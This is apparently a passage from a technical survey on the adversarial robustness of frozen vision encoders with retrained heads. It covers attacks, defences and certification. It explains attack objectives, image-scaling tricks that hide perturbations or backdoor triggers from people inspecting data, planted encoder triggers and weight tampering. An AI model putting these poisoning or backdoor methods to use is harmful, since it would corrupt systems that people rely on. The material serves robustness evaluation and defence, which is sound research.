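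Another approach alters the image before it reaches the encoder. *Dithering Defense* rounds each colour channel to a few levels, spreads each pixel's rounding error over its neighbours, and then blurs the result. This is meant to break up the fine pattern of a perturbation while preserving the image's content. The method requires no training, so it suits a frozen encoder such as DINOv2.

The table shows accuracy on a set of everyday photographs, with a small DINOv2 and a radius of 3/255. The stronger attack, SIA, optimizes perturbations to stay effective when the image is changed.

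| Treatment of the image | Clean | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Blur | 90.8% | 88.6% | 69.7% |
| Dithering to three levels | 91.7% | 87.8% | 75.2% |
| Dithering to three levels, then blur | 90.8% | 89.0% | 79.6% |

Blur alone accounts for most of the benefit, and dithering adds about 10 points under SIA.

In this classification test, the attacker knew the encoder and the head but not the defence, dithering and blur. Image retrieval has no classes, so the attack there used only the encoder. It cut the retrieval score from 84.5 to 0.6 per cent without the defence and to 71.7 per cent with it. Attacks on PaliGemma also used only its image encoder, and lowered accuracy on open-ended questions about pictures from 77.1 to 32.7 per cent. The defence raised accuracy under attack to 61.7 per cent but lowered accuracy on clean images by 10 points.

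An attacker who anticipated the dithering did only slightly better on the classification task, lowering accuracy from 79.6 to 77.3 per cent. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack as described imitated the rounding but not the blur. One of its settings failed even on the undefended model, which kept 91.6 per cent accuracy, so the attack's failures were not always due to the defence. A convincing test would include the rounding, blur, encoder and head together.

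### Why knowledge of the head still matters

An attacker who knows the head can use any perturbation available to an attacker who knows only the encoder, and can also check which perturbations change the prediction. Robust accuracy under an encoder-only attack is therefore at best an upper limit on robust accuracy against an attacker who knows both.

In the earlier example, the head predicts A for the features (3, 1), and B is the nearest rival. Suppose the encoder allows a displacement of 1.8 along (0, 1) or 1.5 along (−1, 1). An attacker who just pushes the features as far as possible chooses the first, and the prediction stays A. An attacker who knows the head chooses the second, which is shorter but changes the prediction to B. Mousavi and colleagues' two attacks on their speech system differed in the same way.

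Similarly, pulling features towards those of another image may fail because they can't get close enough to that target, even though a much smaller movement in another direction would cross the boundary. Knowing the head can help the attacker unless every allowed displacement is too short to reach any boundary, and a failed attack on the encoder can't show that all of them are too short.

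## What happens when the attack targets the head or the whole system?

An attacker who knows the head can choose which way to push the features, and this is the proper test of a classifier built on a frozen encoder. An attack on the encoder alone looks for the perturbation that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 .$$

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, take this approach against public image encoders. An attack through the head solves a different problem:

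$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{j\neq y}\ (w_j-w_y)\cdot g(x+\delta).$$

This is the lead of the strongest rival class $j$ over the correct class $y$, and the classifier errs when it is positive. As in the margin argument, the attack changes this lead by $(w_j-w_y)\cdot\Delta g$. For a given rival, the attacker therefore wants the displacement with the largest component along $w_j-w_y$, regardless of its total length.

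With many features and few classes, most directions in feature space have no effect on the classification. The differences between the ten rows of weights in a ten-class head span at most nine dimensions, while a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. Movement in the other 2,039 dimensions leaves every score gap unchanged. A random displacement typically has only about 7 per cent of its length in those nine dimensions. Real displacements are not random, but the first objective does not favour them.

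The attacker also has to pick the right rival class, which may not be the one with the second-highest score. Suppose class B scores 1 below the correct class and their weights differ by a vector of length 0.5, while class C scores 2 below and the difference has length 4. Dividing each score gap by the length gives normalised margins of 2 for B and 0.5 for C, so C is much closer. AutoAttack partly deals with this by running one of its versions of PGD against up to nine rival classes in turn.

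### Heads that hide their gradients

An attack through the head can still fail for reasons that have nothing to do with robustness. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. If $z_i$ is the score of class $i$ and $p_i$ its softmax probability, one can rearrange the gradient that Croce and Hein give as

$$\nabla_x\,\ell=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x(z_i-z_y).$$

Each incorrect class's gradient is multiplied by that class's probability. If the correct class's logit leads by 10, an incorrect class's probability is below 0.00005. Such small gradients do little harm to PGD in the ℓ∞ norm, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. But once the lead exceeds about 100, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probabilities to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

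Shafahi and colleagues seem to have run into this fault when they replaced the linear head with a small network. They trained the heads on clean CIFAR-100 images using frozen ImageNet encoders, with 2,048 units in every hidden layer. With the ordinary encoder, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was practically zero with up to two hidden layers, 0.31 per cent with three and 6.61 per cent with five. A deeper head should not make an unstable encoder stable, so they suspected the loss. The linear head had fitted only 88.84 per cent of the training images, whereas a head with one hidden layer fitted all of them, which lets it become extremely confident.

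They repeated the attack with the CW loss, $\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y$, which is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit and so contains no probabilities. Robust accuracy with the ordinary encoder fell back to 0.00 per cent. With the robust encoder, the classifier stayed robust to the same attack as they added hidden layers. Robustness again depended on the encoder, and the extra layers did not improve clean test accuracy either.

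The CW loss still depends on the scale of the scores, so an extreme rescaling could cause numerical trouble. Croce and Hein remove the dependence by dividing the lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

On the 43 models compared, the CW loss was up to 21 per cent worse than the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss and never more than 5 per cent better. The DLR loss needs at least three classes, and the version that targets one rival class at a time needs four. This matters for downstream tasks with only two or three classes. With a linear head, the attacker can instead minimise the normalised margin, which is also unaffected by rescaling and is defined for two classes.

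### Features that change at random

Randomness causes a different fault. The classifiers in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* add fresh noise η to each image before computing its features:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\eta .$$

The setting $t$ determines how much noise replaces the image. An ordinary attack computes each gradient with one draw of the noise, and the next step uses another. Part of each step is fitted to noise that is already gone. The attacker should instead raise the loss averaged over the noise, and can estimate its gradient from $n$ draws:

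$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\ell(x,\eta)\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_x\,\ell(x,\eta_k).$$

Researchers call this averaging expectation over transformation (EOT). According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, it could lower the reported 46.0 per cent to 17.3.

The original results already contained signs of trouble. In the table, APGD is the self-adjusting PGD that forms part of AutoAttack.

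| Head on frozen diffusion features | Clean | One gradient step | 10-step PGD | 20-step PGD | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, t = 30 | 77.0% | 64.9% | 77.4% | 49.2% | 40.9% | 5% |
| Attention, t = 50 | 81.0% | 47.5% | 81.0% | 34.1% | 33.4% | 46% |
| Attention, t = 90 | 73.0% | 48.0% | 73.8% | 39.4% | 44.4% | 56% |

Ten steps of PGD did no damage, although a single gradient step did a lot, so the ten-step attack was probably misconfigured. AutoAttack left the attention heads with about 12 points more accuracy than APGD did, even though it includes APGD and should be at least as strong. All the AutoAttack results are whole percentages, which would fit a test on only 100 images, so sampling error may explain part of the gap, and the noise probably explains the rest.

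A tester can check for this ordering, because more steps, a larger radius or a bigger collection of attacks should never raise robust accuracy by more than sampling error. A tester can also fix the noise, which makes the classifier deterministic, and then attack it as usual. In the fixed-noise test of a linear head mentioned earlier, some robustness remained at small radii. RobustBench avoids the problem by excluding defences that rely on randomness at prediction time.

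Another way to test an attack is to run it on a model that ought to fail. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) describes a randomised classifier with the same architecture as the main model, but trained with cross-entropy instead of the generator's own loss. The adaptive attack reduced this classifier's robust accuracy to 0 per cent, so randomness alone did not defeat the attack, though the attack might still be weaker against the main model.

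### Nearest-neighbour heads

Some systems have no trained head. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) studies one that spots defective industrial parts after seeing only a few good ones. A frozen DINOv2 turns each small patch of the reference photographs into a feature vector, and the system stores these vectors. It scores each patch of a new photograph by the distance from its feature vector to the nearest stored one. The image's score is the average of the highest 1 per cent of its patch scores.

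The margin condition doesn't apply here, but a similar argument does. Let $D(p)$ be the distance from a patch's features $p$ to the nearest stored vector. By the triangle inequality,

$$|D(p+\Delta)-D(p)|\le\|\Delta\|_2 ,$$

so the distance can't change by more than the features do. (Khan and Krawczyk scale all vectors to length 1 and use half the squared distance, which puts patches in the same order.) If an attack can move features by at most $r$, it can't reverse the order of a good and a defective patch whose distances differ by more than $2r$. A robust encoder should therefore help a nearest-neighbour detector too.

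Khan and Krawczyk did not test that, because their DINOv2 had no adversarial training. As an attack moves a patch's features, the nearest stored vector keeps changing, which makes the gradients too erratic for PGD. Running PGD directly on the detector would therefore have overstated its robustness. They instead trained a small network to predict the nearest-neighbour distance from the features, attacked that network, and scored the altered images with the real detector.

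The measure here is AUROC, the chance that a random defective image scores higher than a random good one. Chance level is 50 per cent. These results are for four reference images and a radius of 8/255:

| Dataset | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, with defence | Adaptive attack on the defence | Adversarially trained detector, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.5% | 25.8% | 76.2% | 67.1% | 68.3% |
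| VisA | 91.2% | 24.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% | 75.8% |
| MPDD | 78.7% | 32.1% | 59.4% | 55.4% | 70.6% |

Without a defence, the attack mostly reversed the ranking. A simple non-parametric head is evidently no protection for an ordinary encoder.

The defence shifts the image by a few pixels at random, takes the median score over eight shifted copies, and passes the features through a small network trained to undo perturbations. The adaptive attack follows gradients through all of this and averages over ten random shifts per step. On VisA it did slightly less damage than the attack that ignored the defence, and a measure of how well the detector locates defects was 79.1 per cent under the adaptive attack, compared with 72.1 per cent under the other. A better-informed attacker should not do worse, so the adaptive attack was probably weaker there than it could have been. Khan and Krawczyk's conclusion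 that gradient masking can't explain their results is therefore too strong.

The last column shows PatchGuard, a detector with an adversarially trained encoder. It was well ahead on two of the three datasets and slightly ahead of the adaptively attacked defence on the third. This fits the argument that stable features help, but PatchGuard was also trained for the same task and had the full training sets instead of four images.

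### Resizing, cropping and normalisation

Before an image reaches the encoder, software usually resizes and crops it and then rescales its pixel values. If $t$ stands for these steps, the whole system computes

$$f(x)=W\,g(t(x)),$$

and the displacement that matters is $g(t(x+\delta))-g(t(x))$. A stated radius therefore means little unless we know whether it limits the change to $x$ or to $t(x)$.

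Resizing an image usually doesn't increase the ℓ∞ size of an attacker's changes. Most methods compute each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, so if no original value changes by more than 4/255, no resized value does either. (Bicubic resizing uses some negative weights and can exceed this limit slightly.) But the attacker has more freedom when changing the image after enlargement, as with Nern's CIFAR images. At 224 pixels a side, a CIFAR image has 150,528 colour values instead of 3,072, so measuring the radius after enlargement gives a harder test.

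Enlarging an image sevenfold in each direction by copying pixels turns one changed value into 49, which makes the perturbation seven times as long in the ℓ2 norm. For an encoder trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3 on 224-pixel images, the equivalent radius on the original CIFAR images is therefore only 0.43.

Normalisation makes it easy to test the wrong attack radius. Encoders trained on ImageNet typically divide pixel values by a standard deviation of about 0.225, so a limit of 8/255 on the normalised values is a radius of only about 1.8/255 on the original pixel scale. Khan and Krawczyk avoid this mistake by dividing both the radius and the step size by the standard deviation of each colour channel.

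*RobustBench* (2020) allows ImageNet models to use different resolutions and crops, which it treats as design choices like the architecture. It applies the same radius of 4/255 to all of them because the ℓ∞ limit acts on each value separately, but it acknowledges that the attacker's search space is then not fully comparable between models. For a deployed system, it makes sense to measure the radius at the input the attacker controls, which is often the uploaded file.

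### Attacks that ignore the preprocessing

*Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) is the main study of how preprocessing affects attacks. The attacker can only send images to an ImageNet classifier and see the predicted class, and tries to cause an error with the smallest possible ℓ2 change to the original image. A standard attack needed an average change of 3.7 against the classifier alone, and 28.5 when a preprocessing step such as resizing or compression came first.

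The attack was less effective because it used queries and perturbation on changes that the preprocessing discarded, not because the system had become more robust. Cropping an image from 256 to 224 pixels a side, for example, removes the border. Attacks that didn't account for this needed perturbations 8 to 16 per cent larger, about the increase expected from perturbing pixels that are then removed. When Sitawarin and colleagues removed the border before attacking, one attack's average perturbation fell from 4.2 back to 3.6, the same as with no cropping.

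Resizing takes one more step. It is a linear operation, so a matrix $M$ turns the original pixels into the resized ones. The attacker first finds a harmful change $d$ to the resized image and then computes the smallest change to the original that produces it:

$$\delta=M^{+}d,$$

where $M^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $M$. With nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps one pixel from each block and drops the rest, the solution is to alter only the pixels that survive. Sitawarin and colleagues could often identify the preprocessing with a few hundred queries, and attacks that used this knowledge became as effective as attacks on the bare classifier. The study used a non-robust network, but the waste does not depend on the network.

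A test can also make the system look weaker than it is if it attacks the encoder's input directly and never runs the result through the whole system. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) warns about this for attacks transferred between image classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) measured the effect for a classifier of sensor data. When the attack left out the system's normalisation or padding, the attack software reported robust accuracies 9 to 23 points lower than those found by passing the altered signals through the whole system. Many of the attacks counted as successes exceeded the real perturbation limits or no longer fooled the classifier in the whole system.

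But the higher figures may also be wrong, since an attack designed around the preprocessing might have found perturbations that survive it. This matters especially where normalisation depends on each input, because changing a few values can then shift all the others. Including every step in the attack and confirming the result on the finished system corrects both errors.

### Images that change when the software shrinks them

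Resizing can also let through a much larger attack. An attacker can make a large picture that looks like one thing and becomes another when the software shrinks it. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, write the problem as finding the smallest change Δ to a source image $S$ such that the shrunken result nearly equals a chosen target $T$:

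$$\min_\Delta\|\Delta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta)-T\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

This works because some resizing methods ignore most of the pixels. A method that shrinks an image from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side by keeping some pixels and discarding the rest uses less than 5 per cent of the original pixels. The attacker needs to change only the pixels that are kept, and can change them completely, because the scattered dots are hard to see.

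A robust encoder doesn't help against this attack because, after resizing, it receives a clean picture of the target class, which the head classifies correctly. Quiring and colleagues point out that the attack would succeed even on a network immune to adversarial examples. This doesn't contradict the stability argument, because the altered pixels change by far more than any usual ℓ∞ radius. However, a robustness test that starts from resized images would never reveal the attack. The remedy is a resizing method such as area scaling, which gives every original pixel equal weight.

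In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) combined the two weaknesses. They hid an ordinary adversarial perturbation, rather than a whole picture, in the pixels that survive resizing from 672 to 224 pixels a side. After 10,000 queries to an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the attack succeeded 74 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the same attack on the small image. To compare the two sizes fairly, they divided the length of each perturbation by the resizing factor. Of the five defences against image-scaling attacks that they tested, only one stopped the combined attack from exploiting the resizing. It worked because it picks pixels at random from each neighbourhood, which on average gives them all equal weight.

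A robust encoder should help somewhat against the combined attack, since it still receives a perturbation that it may be able to withstand. How much it helps depends on the perturbation's size after resizing, which can be larger than the faint change to the original image suggests. Gao and colleagues note that the attacker doesn't gain this advantage under the ℓ∞ norm, because hiding a change among unaltered pixels doesn't make the largest change any smaller.

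### Perturbations in another norm

The margin condition holds for any kind of perturbation, but a measured displacement applies only to the kind used to measure it. For example, an ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.5 on a CIFAR image changes each of the 3,072 values by about 2/255 if it is spread evenly, which is well within an ℓ∞ training radius of 8/255. If the same perturbation is concentrated in one value, it changes that value by about 127/255, and ℓ∞ training gives no direct reason to expect stability.

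Training against perturbations in one norm does seem to help against another in practice. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reports a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. Under AutoAttack, it had 63.35 per cent robust accuracy at that radius and 66.70 per cent against ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.5. A variant that also learned from the features of an image generator gained only 0.25 points on the first test but 2 points on the second, so robust accuracy in one norm does not determine robust accuracy in the other. These were complete networks on their original task, and a frozen encoder with a new head may behave differently. Within the same norm, inherited robustness falls quickly once perturbations exceed the training radius.

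### Mislabelled data for the head

The stability argument takes the head as given, so it doesn't protect the data from which the head learns. When the head trains on an image with features $g(x)$ and label $c$, one gradient step with learning rate η changes the weights of class $c$ by

$$\eta\,(1-p_c)\,g(x).$$

If an image's label is wrong, a training step pulls the wrong class's weights towards that image's features. With enough such examples, the head assigns the image and others like it to the wrong class. A robust encoder doesn't prevent this mistake and may even make it more consistent, because perturbed copies of the image will have nearly the same features and be misclassified the same way.

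An attacker can also leave the labels correct and alter the images, so that a training picture labelled "dog" has the features of a particular cat. A robust encoder helps against this if the alteration must stay within the radius within which it is robust, because the features can't move far enough. That protection is lost if the attacker hides a different picture in the file that appears only when the image is resized. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) describes this method. A person checking the full-size training images would see little sign of it.

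### Planted triggers

A trigger is a pattern, such as a small black square, that makes a model give an answer chosen by the attacker. An attacker who trains the encoder can make it give every image with the square nearly the same features as images of a chosen kind of object. Freezing the encoder preserves this behaviour exactly, so a head trained on clean images assigns images with the square to whichever class contains that object.

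The square changes a few pixels by a large amount, so it lies outside the usual ℓ∞ radius. An encoder can be very stable within that radius and still respond strongly to the square, so even high robust accuracy is no evidence that a public encoder's makers were honest.

The attacker may instead put the trigger in the head's training images and label them with the desired class. The head can learn this association only if the frozen features capture the trigger. A robust encoder may suppress a very faint trigger, but robust training does not push it to suppress a conspicuous one, which an attacker can use image scaling to hide from anyone inspecting the data. Quiring and colleagues found that analysing an image's frequencies detected 90 per cent of triggers hidden this way, and comparing pixels with their neighbours detected at least 75 per cent. The frequency method failed once attackers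 adapted to it, but the pixel comparison still worked, so they recommend using both.

### Altered weights and a second input

An attacker who can edit the stored head can change the prediction without touching the image. To make class $j$ overtake $y$ on an input with features $g(x)$, the attacker can add to $w_j$ a vector that points along $g(x)$ and is slightly longer than the score gap divided by $\|g(x)\|_2$. In the earlier example with features (3, 1), where A leads B by 2, a change of length 0.64 to B's weights is enough. Changing the constant that some heads add to each score is even simpler and affects every input at once.

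Accidental or induced memory faults can have the same effect. In the standard 32-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it to about $1.7\times10^{38}$, and that one weight then determines the prediction for almost every image. A stable encoder does not prevent this. Checking a cryptographic hash of the weights detects a changed file, but not a fault that occurs after loading.

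If a system also accepts text, an attacker can target that text. With CLIP, they can alter the class texts that supply the head's weights. In a vision-language model, a user can put misleading instructions in the text prompt. A robust image encoder prevents neither attack because the text never passes through it. Robust text encoders reduce the first problem, but their robustness covers only small changes to a text, and an attacker may be free to write a new one.

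## Can the inherited robustness be proved?

Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because the attack may have missed harmful perturbations. Certificates supply a lower limit. This is the certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right with a proof that no perturbation within the radius changes the prediction:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{true robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

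The two limits can differ widely. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, points out that a network may be very hard to fool even if nobody can prove it. A linear classifier, by contrast, is easy to certify, but its certificates are small if its margins are small.

### From a margin to a safe radius

The margin condition becomes a certificate once we prove a limit on how far a perturbation can move the features. Suppose the encoder is $L$-Lipschitz, so a perturbation moves the features by at most $L$ times its ℓ2 length. If $m$ is the smallest normalised margin for an input, no perturbation shorter than $m/L$ can change the prediction.

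The earlier image with features (3, 1) had a smallest normalised margin of 1.41. If $L=2$, its prediction is safe against every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below 1.41/2, or about 0.71. On a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 colour values, this covers every ℓ∞ perturbation up to about 3/255. To cover 8/255, $L$ would have to be at most about 0.8.

Certificates for whole networks usually divide the score gap by √2 times the network's Lipschitz constant. In this example, the bound on that constant is 2√2, which gives a radius of only 0.5. The normalised margin gives a larger radius because it uses the actual weights of the competing classes.

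### Why an attack cannot supply the constant

Measuring the displacement with an attack and comparing it with the margin does not prove robustness. If PGD moves the features by at most 1.2 and the margin is 1.41, another perturbation might still move them by 1.5, across the boundary.

Nern and colleagues made this comparison for each test image, using the same encoders and radii as in their transfer experiments.

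| Encoder and new task | Images meeting the condition | Robust accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to Intel Image | 56.2% | 85.3% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 16% |
| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image | 26.3% | 56.8% |
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 13.4% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | 10.1% | 56.2% |

Every image that met the condition withstood the attack. This is good evidence that the condition identifies stable predictions, but the first column is not certified accuracy, because Nern and colleagues found the displacements with 20 steps of PGD and may have underestimated some. They also used PGD to attack the classifier. A fault that made PGD search badly could therefore let too many images meet the condition and also keep the attack from changing their predictions.

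An appendix gives different shares for the same three tests of the CIFAR-100 encoder: 27.1 per cent for Intel Image, 11.3 for CIFAR-10 and 4.6 for Fashion-MNIST. It reports the same clean and robust accuracy, and the paper doesn't explain the difference in shares. Nern and colleagues suggest that attacking the encoder before transfer could provide guarantees afterwards, but that would require a proved upper limit on the displacement.

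*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) calls a result fully certified if the Lipschitz constant is known, and conditionally certified if the result depends on an estimate being at least as large as the true constant. It classes anything else as empirical protection. Nern's figures are at best conditionally certified.

### Encoders with a known constant

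Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes, so no known method is practical for large networks in general. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound, but it is usually too loose to be useful. For example, fifty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of more than 600 million.

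Transformers such as DINOv2 and CLIP's larger image encoders rely on attention layers, which have no finite Lipschitz constant when inputs are unbounded. Pixel values are bounded, so a finite constant can exist for images, but it may be far too large to give a useful guarantee. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

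The alternative is to build the encoder from layers whose constant is at most 1, so that the product is also at most 1. A linear layer does this if its weight matrix never lengthens a vector. Some methods only penalise violations during training, which doesn't quite guarantee this property. Others compute the weights with a formula that always produces a suitable matrix, or restrict each training step to such matrices. Certifying an image then takes a single pass through the network.

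A constant of this kind would suit a reusable encoder well because it holds for all inputs. Nern's ImageNet encoder became unstable on unfamiliar images. Such images can't increase the largest displacement that a proved constant allows, though they can still have small margins.

Small margins are a serious limitation. Brau and colleagues warn that a network trained without regard to margins gives correct certificates with radii close to zero. An encoder's makers can't train it to separate classes they don't yet know about, but the downstream user can train the head with a loss such as

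$$\max\big(0,\ L\varepsilon-m(x)\big),$$

where $m(x)$ is the normalised margin of the correct class and is negative if the prediction is wrong. This adapts a loss that Brau and colleagues describe for whole networks. It reaches zero once the image is certified at radius ε, but no head can create a separation that the features lack.

*LipNeXt* (2026) scales these networks to more than a billion weights and reports certified robustness on ImageNet 8 per cent above earlier work at an ℓ2 radius of 1, and 3 per cent above it at 36/255. These results are for the network's own task, so they don't measure how large the margins would be with a new head.

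### Certifying a majority vote

Randomised smoothing requires no knowledge of the network's internals. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. Every noisy copy goes through the frozen encoder and the linear head.

A small change to the input only shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps with the old one and the vote can't change much. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability $p$ above one half, the vote stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

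$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$. For σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.99, the radius is about 0.58. The true $p$ is unknown, so one estimates a lower bound from the votes, with a small chance that the bound is wrong. The certificate applies only to the voting classifier, so the deployed system must also vote.

Ordinary encoders perform poorly on heavily noisy images. One remedy is to train the head on noisy images. Another is denoised smoothing, which removes noise from each copy before classification and so can leave the encoder unchanged. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes it as a powerful way to build the underlying classifier.

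Petrov and Kwiatkowska applied smoothing to linear heads on MOCOv2 and trained the heads on ImageNet images with added noise. At a radius of 0.935, certified accuracy was three times as high with an adversarially trained encoder as with an ordinary one. The average certified radius among correctly classified images rose from 0.56 to between 0.73 and 0.78, depending on the attack used in adversarial training. This is direct evidence that a more stable encoder gives a linear head more provable robustness, but only on the dataset used to train the encoder.

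The threefold gain may rest on only a few of the 200 test images. The test used σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and allowed a 0.1 per cent chance of error. Under those settings, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 0.95, so certified accuracy at 0.935 counts only images with practically unanimous votes.

The radius is also small compared with the attacks described earlier. A change of length 0.935, spread evenly over a 224×224 image, alters each colour value by about 0.6/255. An ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 can produce a change of length 6.

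This may explain why adversarial training more than doubled MOCOv3's average certified radius, from 0.13 to between 0.31 and 0.39, yet made it easier to impersonate one image with another. The impersonation attacks could use perturbations many times larger than any certified radius.

The other drawback is the amount of computation. Certifying 200 images took 20 million passes through the encoder, about as many as it takes to go through the ImageNet training set 16 times.

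### Certifying the features themselves

A certificate based on votes applies to only one head. For a shared encoder, certifying the features once would be more useful, because each user could then compare the result with their own head's margins.

Averaging the features over noisy copies of the input makes a proof possible. *RetrievalGuard* (2022) proves that the averaged encoder has a bounded Lipschitz constant, even if the original encoder's is unbounded. If the original features have length 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the constant is at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, or about 0.8/σ. With σ = 0.25, this is 3.2, so a normalised margin of 0.3 gives a safe radius of about 0.09.

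*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova et al., 2022) applies this kind of argument to classifiers that assign an input to the nearest class prototype in feature space. With Euclidean distance, such a classifier is also a linear head, because the difference between the squared distances to two prototypes is linear in the features. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) uses smoothed image and graph encoders to certify predictions after adaptation.

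*Center Smoothing* (2021) replaces the average with the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. Suppose that, for every allowed perturbation, the ball of radius $R$ around the original centre contains more than half of the perturbed input's noisy outputs. The smallest ball containing at least half of those outputs then has a radius of at most $R$. The two balls overlap because one contains more than half of the outputs and the other at least half, so their centres are at most $2R$ apart. If $2R$ is below the normalised margin at the original centre, no allowed perturbation changes a linear head's prediction.

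Petrov and Kwiatkowska used center smoothing to compare encoders without labels. They expressed the guaranteed limits relative to typical distances between clean images. The adversarially trained versions of MOCOv2 were more robust than the original by this measure too.

### How far certified and attacked results differ

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the cosine similarity between the clean features and the smoothed features of an attacked image. Let $S$ be the average of $(1+\cos)/2$ over noisy copies, where $\cos$ is the similarity between the features of the noisy copy and those of the clean image. For any perturbation of length up to $r$, the similarity is at least

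$$2\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(S)-r/\sigma\big)-1,$$

provided that $\Phi^{-1}(S)$ exceeds $r/\sigma$. If the average similarity under noise is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, for example, a perturbation of length 0.25 leaves it at 0.75 or more.

They kept three image encoders frozen and added a small denoiser before each and a small correcting network after it. For CLIP at σ = 0.5, these additions raised the average radius within which similarity provably stays above 0.5; it went from 0.10 to 0.46. The table gives the share of images whose similarity provably stays above 0.5, then the share whose similarity stayed above 0.5 under APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD.

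| Frozen encoder | Proved, radius 0.5 | Proved, radius 0.75 | Attacked, radius 0.5 | Attacked, radius 2 | Attacked, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.2% | 0.8% | 100% | 98.0% | 58.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 56.4% | 2.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 45.8% |
| EVA-CLIP | 22.0% | 0.0% | 92.2% | 30.2% | 5.0% |

For CLIP at radius 0.5, the true share is between 37.2 and 100 per cent. The figures measured under attack may also be much too high. At radius 8, ordinary PGD left 79.8 per cent of CLIP's images above the threshold, while APGD left 5.4 per cent. The test images came from the same 50 ImageNet classes as the images used to train the added networks, so the proved shares could be lower on unfamiliar tasks. Each certificate required 10,000 noisy copies of the image.

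A guaranteed similarity of 0.5 also protects a prediction only when the margin is large. Xia and colleagues derive the similarity needed to protect a prediction, and for features and class vectors of length 1 it is $\sqrt{1-m^2}$, where $m$ is the normalised margin. A similarity of 0.5 is therefore enough only if the margin exceeds 0.87. In the earlier CLIP example, the margin was about 0.06, so the similarity would have to stay above 0.998. A vote has an advantage here because it is unaffected by feature movements that don't change the predicted class.

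### Formal verification after retraining the head

Formal verification describes the network and the allowed perturbations as constraints and checks whether any perturbation can change the prediction. A complete verifier eventually gives a definite answer, but the problem is NP-complete even for common, simple networks, so complete verification is impractical for large encoders. Incomplete verifiers are faster because they check a larger, simpler set that contains all possible outputs, but they sometimes can't determine whether the prediction is robust.

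A frozen encoder could save some of this work. Once an incomplete verifier has enclosed all the features an image can have under attack, checking a new linear head only requires finding the smallest score gap within that enclosure. The enclosure must still be tight enough to be useful, and every new image needs its own.

The bachelor's thesis *Transfer Learning of Robustness for Image Classification Neural Networks* (Wünsch, 2026) comes close to testing verification after retraining. Wünsch retrained the last layers of adversarially trained networks on clean images, transferring from handwritten digits to a larger set of digits and letters, and from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. About 66 per cent of the robustness remained, and retraining was roughly 10 to 250 times faster than adversarial training from scratch.

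Wünsch explains both kinds of verification but measures robustness with PGD, searching for the smallest radius at which the attack causes an error. Each result is therefore an upper limit on the safe radius. PGD may overestimate this radius more for one network than for another, so the true share of robustness retained could be higher or lower than 66 per cent.
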